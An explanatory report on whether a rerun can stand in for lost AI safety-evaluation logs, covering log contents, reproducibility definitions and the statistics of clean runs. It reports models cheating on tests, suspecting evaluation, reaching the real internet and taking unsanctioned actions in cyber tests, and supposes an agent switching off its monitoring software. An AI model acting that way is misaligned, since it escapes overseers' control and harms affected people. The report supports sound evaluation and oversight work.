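# Whether an AI safety result still stands when its lost evaluation logs are regenerated

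## What an evaluation log records and what is lost with it

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves, or what harm it could do, under conditions the tester fixed in advance. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards, but most people who rely on them see only a few numbers, such as a count of harmful actions. The evaluation log behind those numbers is the full stored record of the test run: the settings, prompts, model outputs, tool calls, environment responses and grading.

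Sometimes an evaluation's logs are lost but its numerical results remain. The developer or evaluator can then rerun the test and file the new logs in place of the old ones. Whether the original result still stands depends a good deal on what only the old logs recorded.

### How a safety evaluation runs

The tester starts with a set of scenarios. In a cybersecurity test, a scenario may be a capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a simulated computer system. In a test of conduct, it may be an ordinary office job with a forbidden shortcut that the model could take. The model usually works as an agent: it takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step, often hundreds of times. A scaffold of prompts, tools and loops lets it work this way. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, runs its tools, and records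 and grades the result. The grader may be a simple text match, a program, or a second language model with a marking guide.

Testers run each scenario many times. In one case study, AISI ran nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts per model on each task, for a total of 6,390 attempts. Each agent had a sealed-off Linux machine and five tools, including one for submitting flags. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller run of the same kind, with ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, for a total of 400.

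The repetition is necessary because the same model, given the same scenario, does not always do the same thing. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, its probability at temperature T is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Take a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 99 to 1, and at temperature 2 it becomes 75 to 25. For an agent, one unlikely token early on can mean opening a different file, and everything after that may go differently. (Lowering the temperature to zero removes the random draw, though numerical effects in the hardware can still change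 the output.)

### What the log holds

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides log material into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are what the agent receives before it acts, namely the task instructions, the scaffold's configuration and any system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the task). Because these come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received, even with good records. Execution covers each piece of reasoning, each tool call and its result, including error messages. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues also want the grader's input, marking guide and decision stored, because graders introduce errors too.

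A transcript is the part of the log that shows one attempt from start to finish. Most transcripts in the AISI case study had between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words.

AISI's *Log Files* describes the logs written by Inspect, its open-source testing framework. Inspect writes one log for each task, here meaning a whole set of test items. The log's header records the run's status (started, success or error), the task and model names, the creation time, the generation settings, the aggregate results and the token counts. The rest of the log contains a sample for each attempt at each item, with its input, output, target answer and score. Because a full log can reach several gigabytes, Inspect lets users load the header alone or a condensed list of samples that keeps only each one's input, target, error status and score. Either is enough to report the results, but neither includes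 the model's outputs, so someone who loses the full log can no longer check the scores.

Even an intact log has gaps. By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that failed. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a replay study, found a worse gap when it compared a new run with an archived one. The archive included the old outputs, the temperature and the length limit, but not the chat template (the format that wraps a prompt before the model reads it), the rules for when to stop generating, or any checksum of the model's weights. The researchers therefore could not show that the weights they replayed had produced the archived outputs.

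### What a score leaves out

In AISI's case study, for example, one of the nine models, anonymised as B4, had transcripts about 800 messages long in roughly 30% of its attempts. The evaluators examined these transcripts and found that 95% of the model's messages were some variant of an apology and a refusal, typically typed into the tool meant for submitting flags. The score had counted all of these attempts as failures to solve the task. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

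Faults in the test itself can go unnoticed just as easily. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a policy document. The usual score is pass^k, which estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at a task k times out of k. For a task with n attempts and c successes, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. This measure is strict. An agent that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten gets only 0.5 on that task for pass^5, because 126 of the 252 possible sets of five include the failure.

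The researchers searched the logs of 13 agents for suspicious tasks, such as those that almost every agent failed and those on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They gave two language model judges the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the original verdict, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy document; in eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous; and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding those tasks raised the average pass^5 score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

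Some of that rise was to be expected, since low success was one of the signs the researchers searched for, and dropping hard tasks raises any average. The implied pass^5 on the excluded half is under 2%. But the researchers needed the logs to tell hard tasks from broken ones, because either can produce a low score. The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, yet customers who pushed for an exception got GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often.

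In a capability test, faults like these mostly lower the score, which gives a disappointed developer a reason to look for them. In a safety test that counts harmful actions, an agent whose tools are broken, or that refuses at the first message, takes no harmful action, so the attempt counts as a good result and gives the developer no such reason to look. The transcripts therefore matter more for a clean safety result than for a poor capability score.

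A successful score can also mislead, because the agent may have cheated. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses language models to check transcripts for cheating, with a separate flag for cheating that led directly to a solved task. An agent can also do harm that the score isn't designed to count, whether or not it solves the task. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a capture-the-flag challenge with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

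A model may also suspect that it is being tested, and a summary does not distinguish a pass that depends on this suspicion from any other pass. In 96% of attempts at one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suspicion need not change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's figure that a judge model linked the sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, and complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices went. Someone with the transcripts could at least try to find out.

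Researchers can also use stored transcripts to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the test ran. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the real internet from a supposedly closed cybersecurity test, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a batch, which staff found in August while assembling files for the outside evaluator METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had deleted its January transcripts in the spring, a later search could not have found this incident.

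### How logs go missing

Most causes of loss are mundane, and the simplest is that nobody saved the data. *Regimes* (2026), a study of a system that improves its own performance on a memory benchmark, reports that two early runs recorded only the overall change in score. The researchers later added code to store the outcome of each question, but replaying the event records from those two runs does not recover their missing outcomes.

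A setting can do the same without anyone noticing. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, a flag that Anthropic meant for internal use turned off its biological-weapons filters on the platforms where contractors chat with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the flag also turned off the logging of suspicious traffic. These chats were not an evaluation, and their raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them later.

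Logs can also be lost because of how they are stored. By default, Inspect writes its logs to a folder inside the user's working directory. If that directory is on a rented machine that resets when the job ends, the logs are erased. AISI's documentation recommends cloud storage as more permanent, though it warns that users of one such service can overwrite earlier logs unless they give each run its own path. Evaluation logs may also be among the files a company deletes after a set retention period. A crash can destroy part of a log. Inspect saves finished attempts during a run, but it saves less often when a tester runs very many at once, so an interruption can leave few to recover.

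Partial losses are a problem because the missing attempts may differ from the ones that remain. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of how well language models extract structure from prompts, planned 627 outputs and obtained 557. Its researchers note that the 70 gaps are not random, since a model that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), a comparison of answers from 16 models, 40 of 450 runs lacked one model's answer even after automatic retries. The researchers did not fill these gaps, arguing that rerunning only the failures would have applied an unplanned procedure to a selected group and mixed in data from a different period.

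None of these involves a lost safety log replaced by the log of a rerun, and the public record appears to contain no such case. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a replacement log looks like any other unless someone labels it, and a developer who has lost the original has little reason to disclose the loss.

### Three hundred attempts and no transcripts

The rest of this report uses a made-up example. A developer tests an agent in 30 scenarios, each of which gives it a chance to do something harmful, such as deleting records it was told to preserve. The agent attempts each scenario ten times. The harness grades all 300 attempts and writes a summary reporting 0 harmful actions. The developer cites this result when it decides to release the model. Later, it discovers that all the transcripts are gone.

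The summary still shows zero, and that result may be sound. But if the agent had refused to engage as often as B4 did, about 90 of the 300 attempts would be empty. If half the scenarios had been faulty, as half the τ-Bench tasks were, 150 attempts would be in doubt. The grader may also have missed something, or the agent may have guessed that it was being tested. The summary would be the same in all of these cases.

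So the developer runs the 30 scenarios again, ten times each, and now has 300 new transcripts to put in the empty folder.

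## What a rerun can stand in for

A developer with an empty log folder has four possible ways to fill it, and only two of them involve running the model again.

The best option is to find a backup of the original log. A backup supports whatever the original supported, provided the developer can show that nobody has altered it. A checksum, which is a short string computed from a file's contents, helps show this because changing even one letter of the file changes the string.

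If the model's outputs survive and only the scores are missing, the developer can regrade the outputs. *RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the scores of models that answer questions about images depend on the rule that turns raw output into a yes or a no. The researchers had saved the raw scores behind 16,140 of these decisions, so they could apply the rules again without running any model, and every decision came out the same. But regrading works only on saved data. In an older series of tests, one model's results with the answer options reversed were missing, and regrading could not recover them. In the made-up example all the outputs are gone, so the developer cannot regrade them.

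A rerun is any later run made to replace the lost log. An exact regeneration reproduces the original outputs token for token. It recovers the lost text but adds no statistical evidence, because the same 300 attempts produced twice are still 300 attempts. A fresh replication draws new random outputs under the same conditions, so it adds 300 new attempts without recovering any of the original ones.

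Exact regeneration is also hard to prove. Because the original outputs are gone, the developer needs something else to compare the new ones with, such as checksums stored elsewhere. A summary showing 0 harmful actions is not enough, because any rerun with no harmful actions would match it, even if the outputs differed from the originals.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Scientists use "reproducibility" and "replicability" to describe repeating a study, but they disagree about which word means what. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes them by whether the data are new. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. The same investigators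 may carry out these studies in the same laboratory.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) classifies reruns by team and setup instead. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines reproducibility as a different team getting the same result with the original setup, and replicability as a different team getting it with its own setup. Before 2020, ACM used these two terms the other way round. Repeatability means the original team gets the result again with the same setup. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces ACM's scheme to metrology, the science of measurement.

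| What happens | National Academies | ACM since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer regrades saved outputs | reproducibility | repeatability |
| The developer regenerates the outputs exactly | reproducibility | repeatability |
| The developer makes a fresh replication | replicability | repeatability |
| An outside evaluator makes a fresh replication with the developer's harness | replicability | reproducibility |
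| An outside evaluator repeats the test with its own harness | replicability | replicability |
| The developer repeats the test with a changed harness | replicability | no term |

*Reproducibility and quality assurance in MRI* points out the last row's gap in medical scanning, where a hospital may have to repeat its measurements after a scanner upgrade. A developer that reruns a test months later may well be in the same position. In *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026) use a definition that requires independent investigators to reach the same conclusions from the original documentation, so none of the developer's own reruns would count. They also cite a survey of machine learning research in which 45% of papers used the three words interchangeably.

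ACM's distinction between teams matters because a team that repeats its own work can repeat its own errors. Plesser quotes a chemistry textbook's formula for the spread of measurements across laboratories, s_R² = s_r² + s_L², where s_r² is the variance when one laboratory repeats its own measurement and s_L² is the variance due to differences between laboratories. A laboratory that repeats its own work can measure only s_r². Similarly, if a developer's harness has a broken delete command, the agent will delete nothing in either the original run or the rerun, so the two results will agree despite the fault.

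These definitions all concern whether two results agree. They don't settle whether a second record can replace a missing first one, which depends on what someone wants the record to show.

### Claims about the model and claims about the run

"In the original run, the agent took no harmful action in 300 attempts" is a claim about what happened in one run. A claim about the model describes how often it behaves in some way under given conditions, as in "In these scenarios, the agent takes a harmful action in fewer than one attempt in a hundred."

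The original log is a direct record of the run and a sample of the model's behaviour. A fresh replication is another sample of that behaviour, so it can support the claim about the model on its own. Using it to learn about the original run takes two inferences, from the new outputs to the model and from the model to the old run, and the second is weak. If the agent were known to do harm in one attempt in 500, the chance that a run of 300 attempts was clean would be (1 − 1/500)^300, or about 55%, so even perfect knowledge of the model would leave it very uncertain whether the original run was clean.

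### The argument for accepting a rerun

A developer who wants to rely on a fresh replication can argue as follows.

1. The safety conclusion is about the model.
2. The rerun samples the same behaviour under the same conditions.
3. Neither the loss nor the reporting depended on the results.
4. The new log can serve every purpose the old one served.

So the rerun supports the safety conclusion at least as well as the lost log did.

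**The conclusion is about the model.** People run safety tests to learn what a model will do later. Kirgis and colleagues describe a benchmark as a sandbox for predicting how an agent will behave in practice, and say that recording whether the agent succeeded in one run is not enough. Snelleman and colleagues quote the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science".

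In safety work, however, a single occurrence can matter a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching a coding agent's logs for deleted databases, where a few confirmed incidents may be all the evaluator needs. The developer can correctly reply that such an incident matters because it shows what the model can do, which is still a claim about the model. But the evidence for that claim is one particular event, and the next 300 attempts may not contain another. The premise is reliable when the conclusion is that harm is rare, as in the made-up example, but much less so when the conclusion rests on something the model did once.

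**The conditions are the same.** In *What Is a Replication?* (2022), the philosopher Machery says that a replication takes a new sample of whatever the original experiment treated as random. In the made-up example, this means sampling the tokens again while the scenarios, model snapshot and harness stay fixed. Using thirty new scenarios would also test whether the result extends beyond the first thirty. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, consider Machery's account too restrictive about what one can generalise from a replication.

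Nobody can list all the conditions that a rerun would need to match. The National Academies note that an experiment can involve thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious, such as how vigorously to shake a flask. Comparable choices in an evaluation include the chat template and the version of a tool. The lost log also held the settings and prompts, so the best evidence that the conditions match may be gone.

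Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, accept that conditions always differ somewhat, and define a replication as a study whose every possible outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. On this view, the conditions of a rerun need to match the original only in the respects that matter to the claim, which a developer may be able to show from configuration files or a checksum of the weights. But a developer that would have accepted a favorable rerun can't dismiss an unfavorable one because the conditions had changed. It should therefore decide beforehand which differences would disqualify the rerun.

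Lasting faults in the test, such as broken scenarios and habitual refusals, are less of a problem for the argument than they may seem, because they will recur in the rerun and someone can notice them in the new transcripts. A rerun can thus expose much of what the old summary concealed, but not a temporary fault, such as a tool that failed only on the day of the original run.

Treating a rerun as a substitute for lost logs assumes that the results didn't affect whether the logs were lost or which runs were reported. Outsiders have little reason to rely on that. The developer was responsible for keeping the logs, wants a clean result and may be the only party that knows how many reruns it has made. If harm is rare enough, a developer that discards bad runs without disclosing them will eventually get a clean one.

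Readers can resolve some of this doubt without relying on the developer's word. A storage failure that also destroyed unrelated files, or a deletion schedule fixed before the test, probably had nothing to do with the results. For a claim about the model, though, honest reporting of the rerun matters more than whether the loss was accidental. If the developer deleted the log because of what was in it, the old summary loses its value, but a rerun by an outside evaluator who promised to publish any result would still be sound. A new result is unsound if the developer picked it as the best of several reruns, even if the original loss was an accident.

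For many purposes, a new log can replace the lost one. An evaluator can read the new transcripts for broken scenarios, grading errors and signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The new log may even be better if the developer now stores raw requests and responses that it used to discard.

A log also records what happened in a particular run, and a later run can't recover that. When Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and found that a model had reached the real internet in January, the transcripts showed what had happened to actual systems. A rerun in August could at most have shown that the model was capable of something similar. The developer's best reply is to narrow the premise and claim only that the new log can replace the old one for purposes that bear on how often the model does harm. The argument for the safety conclusion then still works, but the developer can no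 longer claim that the new log replaces the old one for every purpose.

### Four cases

Suppose someone tosses a coin 300 times to find out whether it is fair, and the tally sheet burns. Another 300 tosses can replace the lost tally because the question was about the coin, the coin is the same, the fire had nothing to do with the number of heads, and the tally had no other use. The new count will probably differ from the old one (for a fair coin, two counts of 300 typically differ by about 12 heads), but it measures fairness just as well. If two people had bet on the first 300 tosses, however, more tosses could not settle the bet.

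A crash test is less simple, because the test destroys the car. Suppose a laboratory drives a car into a barrier, loses the film and repeats the test with a second car of the same type. The film had more uses than a tally sheet, since engineers would have studied how the door buckled, but they can study the second car's door in the new film. Buyers want to know about the type of car, so they lose nothing important if the second car is a fair example of it. The laboratory should buy that car from an ordinary dealer, because a manufacturer could supply a reinforced one. A developer that has kept the right snapshot is better off, because it can rerun the test on an identical copy of the model's weights, while a second car is never identical to the first.

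Suppose that in one attempt out of 300, the agent switched off the software that was monitoring it. The summary records one harmful action, but the transcripts are lost and a rerun of all 300 attempts produces none. If the agent's true rate is one in 300, the probability of a clean rerun is (1 − 1/300)^300, or about 37%, so the clean result does little to show that the act was a fluke. It also doesn't show what happened in the original attempt. The agent may have misread an error message or reasoned about how to avoid being watched, or the grader may have been wrong and the act may never have happened. Only the lost transcript could have settled this. If the agent switched off the monitor again in the rerun, evaluators could learn a good deal about the model from the new instance, but the agent's reasons might differ from those in the first.

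In the last case, an auditor asks whether the developer's first report was truthful: whether it really ran 300 attempts before the release and found no harm. This is a claim about the run, and a clean rerun hardly touches it. If the model is safe, the rerun will be clean whether the developer carried out the original test or invented the number. A bad rerun is more informative. If the agent now does harm in 30 of 300 attempts, and its true rate is 10%, an honest clean run under the same conditions would have had a probability of 0.9^300, or about two in a hundred trillion. The auditor would have good reason to suspect the report, or else to suspect that the conditions had changed. A rerun can thus discredit the first report, but it can do very little to confirm it. (Courts meet a related problem when a party offers a re-enactment of an event.)

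If the developer had given an outsider a checksum of each transcript when the original run ended, the auditor could use the checksums to confirm that the regenerated transcripts were identical to the originals. The auditor could then count the harmful actions in them.

### Why the old summary still counts

After a clean rerun with readable transcripts, the developer should still count the old summary as evidence, even though nobody can check it any more. This follows from the requirement of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1950. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains it, a scientist's degree of belief should rest on all the relevant evidence available at the time.

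Philosophers found the requirement hard to justify, though it sounds obvious. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A card from a full pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each figure is correct for the evidence behind it, so it isn't clear why anyone should prefer to act on the second. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised this question in 1957, and the statistician I. J. Good answered it in 1967 with a short proof.

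Good considered someone who has to choose an act A_j without knowing which hypothesis H_i is true. The value of the act if the hypothesis is true is u_ij. By choosing at once, the person can expect

max_j Σ_i P(H_i) u_ij.

If the person can first make a free observation with possible outcomes E_k, and then choose the best act for whichever outcome occurs, the expected value is

Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

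The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because choosing the best act for each outcome can't do worse than choosing one act for all of them. It is larger whenever some outcome would change the choice. Good added that consulting a record one already has is a free observation, so the proof also covers old evidence.

Suppose an official has read only the new log and puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 5%. Releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one is worth −10, and holding the model back is worth 0, so release has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Suppose also that an unsafe model would have produced a bad summary 90% of the time, and a safe model 10% of the time. If the official reads the old summary first and releases the model only if that summary is clean, the expected value rises to 0.855 − 0.05 = 0.805.

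The proof assumes that people can put exact probabilities on what they don't know, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not hold for people whose probabilities are imprecise. An official may well have only a vague idea of how far to trust a developer. That makes it harder to decide how much weight to give the summary, but it is a poor reason to delete it.

Without the log, the summary is testimony that nobody can check, so its weight depends on trust in the developer. Even modest doubt removes most of that weight, though not all of it. Let r be the probability that the summary reflects a real and correctly graded run, and assume that otherwise it would report zero harmful attempts whatever the agent did. If the agent does harm in a fraction p of attempts, the probability of a clean summary of 300 attempts is r(1 − p)^300 + (1 − r). When r is 1, a clean summary is about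 20 times as likely from a harmless agent as from one that does harm in 1% of attempts. That ratio falls to about seven when r is 0.9 and about two when r is 0.5.

The rerun adds to whatever evidence remains. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes the overall support for a hypothesis, which depends on all the evidence, from the extra support that one new finding brings. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* argues that a replication always brings more evidence, whether or not it agrees with the first result. The new result does not cancel the old one. If the old summary had shown three harmful actions and the rerun showed none, the developer should report three in 600 attempts and say that it can no longer examine the three. The old summary would also deserve more trust than one showing no harmful actions, since a developer has little reason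 to invent harmful actions by its own model.

If the developer files the 300 new transcripts under the old run's name and date, a reader will mistake them for the transcripts behind the original zero. The reader will think the first result can still be checked and won't know that a second run took place.

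## How much evidence a rerun carries

Suppose the developer labels its rerun honestly, and the 300 new transcripts contain no harmful action either. Two clean runs set an upper limit on how often the agent does harm, but they don't prove that it never does. The limit depends on more than the number of attempts.

### The limit from a clean run

If the agent does harm in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 are harmless is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p where this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1.0%. An agent with a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty.

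The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of attempts, gives almost the same answer. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed such limits in 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers came to recommend them for complications that have not yet occurred. The more familiar error bar, which uses the standard error √(s(1 − s)/n) for an observed rate s over n attempts, fails here because it has no width when s is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas, which rest on the central limit theorem, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

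A clean rerun alone gives the same 1.0% limit as the original. If the developer trusts the old summary and pools the two runs, it has 600 clean attempts and a limit of 0.5%, though an exact regeneration would leave the limit at 1.0%. If the developer only partly trusts the summary, the pooled limit falls in between. It is about 0.56% if the summary has a 90% chance of reflecting a real and correctly graded run, and 0.8% if that chance is 50%.

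Pooling also requires that both runs count the same thing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't show what fraction of those responses were harmful, so a developer with only that summary could not add a new count of harmful responses to it.

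Even the pooled limit of 0.5% would allow 5,000 harmful actions in a million attempts. An agent that does harm once in a thousand attempts has a 74% chance of completing 300 attempts without harm, and Kaur calculates that excluding this rate at the 5% level takes about 3,000 attempts. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also notes, so a rerun of the original size provides little evidence about very rare behavior.

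### Thirty scenarios, ten attempts each

The 1.0% limit applies to the agent's average rate over the 30 scenarios in the test. It holds even if some scenarios are much more dangerous than others, because uneven rates make a clean run less likely for the same average. For example, if two scenarios have rates of 10% each, one attempt at each is clean 81% of the time, compared with 80% if one has a rate of 20% and the other zero.

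But the people deciding on release usually care about situations the test didn't cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and says the two need different calculations. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that even perfect knowledge of the tested tasks leaves uncertainty about the untested ones. Suppose the developer knew for certain that the agent was harmless in all 30 scenarios. If 9.5% of similar scenarios always triggered harm, a random sample of 30 would still include none of them 5% of the time.

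In practice scenarios differ less starkly. The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how alike the attempts at one scenario are. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. At ρ = 0, ten attempts at one scenario are as informative as attempts at ten different ones. At ρ = 1, all ten come out the same way and count as one. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the overall rate, compared with the same number of independent attempts. For m attempts per scenario it is

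1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten attempts per group and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A run of 300 attempts therefore provides about as much evidence as 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81 independent attempts.

The formula comes from survey sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. The corresponding practice in AI evaluation goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error. He also warned against treating repeated answers to one question as independent.

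The 0.3 is an assumption, and a clean run can't be used to check it, because estimating a correlation requires outcomes that vary. The developer has to take a figure from other studies, and published figures differ widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, which made the 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item on one benchmark were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* handles the same problem by resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs.

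Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a correlation estimated on one part of a dataset could predict how much the spread of scores on the rest would grow when the questions came from fewer sources. For 100 mathematics problems built from 10 templates instead of 100, he predicted a spread 3.49 times as large and measured one 3.52 times as large. The correlation was 0.74 for variants of one template but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software repository. A developer with logs from earlier models on the same scenarios could make a similar estimate. However, these figures concern outcomes much more common than serious harm.

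Kaur advises against putting 81 into the earlier formula, which would give a limit of 3.6%, because the design effect is an approximation about variance and 81 is not a real count of attempts. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) also uses for repeated attempts at one task. It gives each scenario its own rate of harm, drawn from a beta distribution with average μ. With a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that m attempts at one scenario are all harmless is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to m − 1. Raising this to the 30th power, setting the result to 5% and solving for μ gives a limit of 2.3% when ρ is 0.3.

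| Correlation | Design effect | 300 attempts are worth | Limit after one clean run | Limit after a second clean run on the same scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.037 | 1.3 | 225 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 81 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 39 | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The last column shows that a rerun may add little. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of the average rate as (τ² + σ²/N)/M, where M is the number of scenarios, N the attempts at each, τ² the variance between scenarios and σ² the average variance within one. A rerun on the same scenarios doubles N but leaves τ² unchanged. At a correlation of 0.3, it narrows an ordinary error bar by about 5%, and further reruns could narrow it by at most 10% in total.

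If the developer instead wrote 30 new scenarios and tried each ten times, a clean result would lower the pooled limit from 2.3% to about 1.2%. Repeating the original 30 scenarios is the right choice if the claim is only about them, but the developer would do better to spend much of its budget on new ones if the claim is about how the agent behaves more widely.

### When the first run caught something

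Now suppose the old summary had reported one harmful action, as in the case of the switched-off monitor. The 37% chance of a clean rerun in that case assumed a true rate of exactly 1 in 300. Nobody knows the true rate, and a Bayesian calculation allows for this by averaging over the possible rates. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, then after one harmful action in 300 attempts the chance that the next 300 are clean is (300 × 301)/(600 × 601), or 25%. Someone who had expected harm to be rare would get a higher figure. Giving equal weight to each tenfold range of rates, so that 0.01% to 0.1% is as plausible as 0.1% to 1%, makes it 50%. (These calculations treat the attempts as independent.)

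A rerun would need about 900 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching an act that occurs in 1 of every 300 attempts. The developer can use fewer attempts if the summary breaks the count down by scenario. Suppose the agent does harm in 10% of attempts at one scenario and never anywhere else. A full rerun includes ten attempts at that scenario, and there is a 35% chance that all ten are harmless. Thirty attempts at that scenario alone would have a 4% chance of missing the behavior.

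If the rerun is clean, the developer may want to leave out the old run and report 0 harmful actions in 300 attempts. Doing so would make the record look clean, but it would raise the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful actions. The limit is 1.0% from the clean run alone and about 0.8% from both runs together, with one harmful action in 600 independent attempts, because the extra attempts more than make up for the one event.

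Kaur compares how far a clean run and a single harmful output should shift someone's belief between a given rate of harm and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the clean run is the stronger evidence when the higher rate is 1%, and the single harmful output is stronger when it is 0.1%. The two are equally strong when the higher rate is about ln 2 divided by the number of attempts. For 300 attempts, that is 0.23%, or one in about 430. Below that rate, one harmful action in the old run is stronger evidence about the rate than a clean rerun. One confirmed instance is also very strong evidence that the agent can take the harmful action at all, while a clean run is almost no evidence that it can't.

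### How little agreement proves

Agreement between the two runs is weak evidence that the original was sound when each run has only a few hundred attempts. Suppose the old summary reported 12 harmful actions in 300 attempts (4%) and the rerun finds 21 in 300 (7%). Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two independent results as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Here the two standard errors are 1.13 and 1.47 percentage points, which combine to 1.86. The difference of 3 points is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the runs would count as consistent even though the rerun found 75% more harmful actions.

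If the true rate had doubled, from 4% to 8%, two runs of this size would show a significant difference only a little over half the time. If the old summary listed zero harmful actions, the rerun would need at least six for a standard two-sided test to show a significant difference.

Comparing the runs scenario by scenario would make the check more precise, but only if the old counts for each scenario still exist. Miller recommends this method for any two sets of results on the same questions. Even with this method, a few verdicts would normally change in a rerun if each scenario was attempted only once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the verdict on a single response from the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time.

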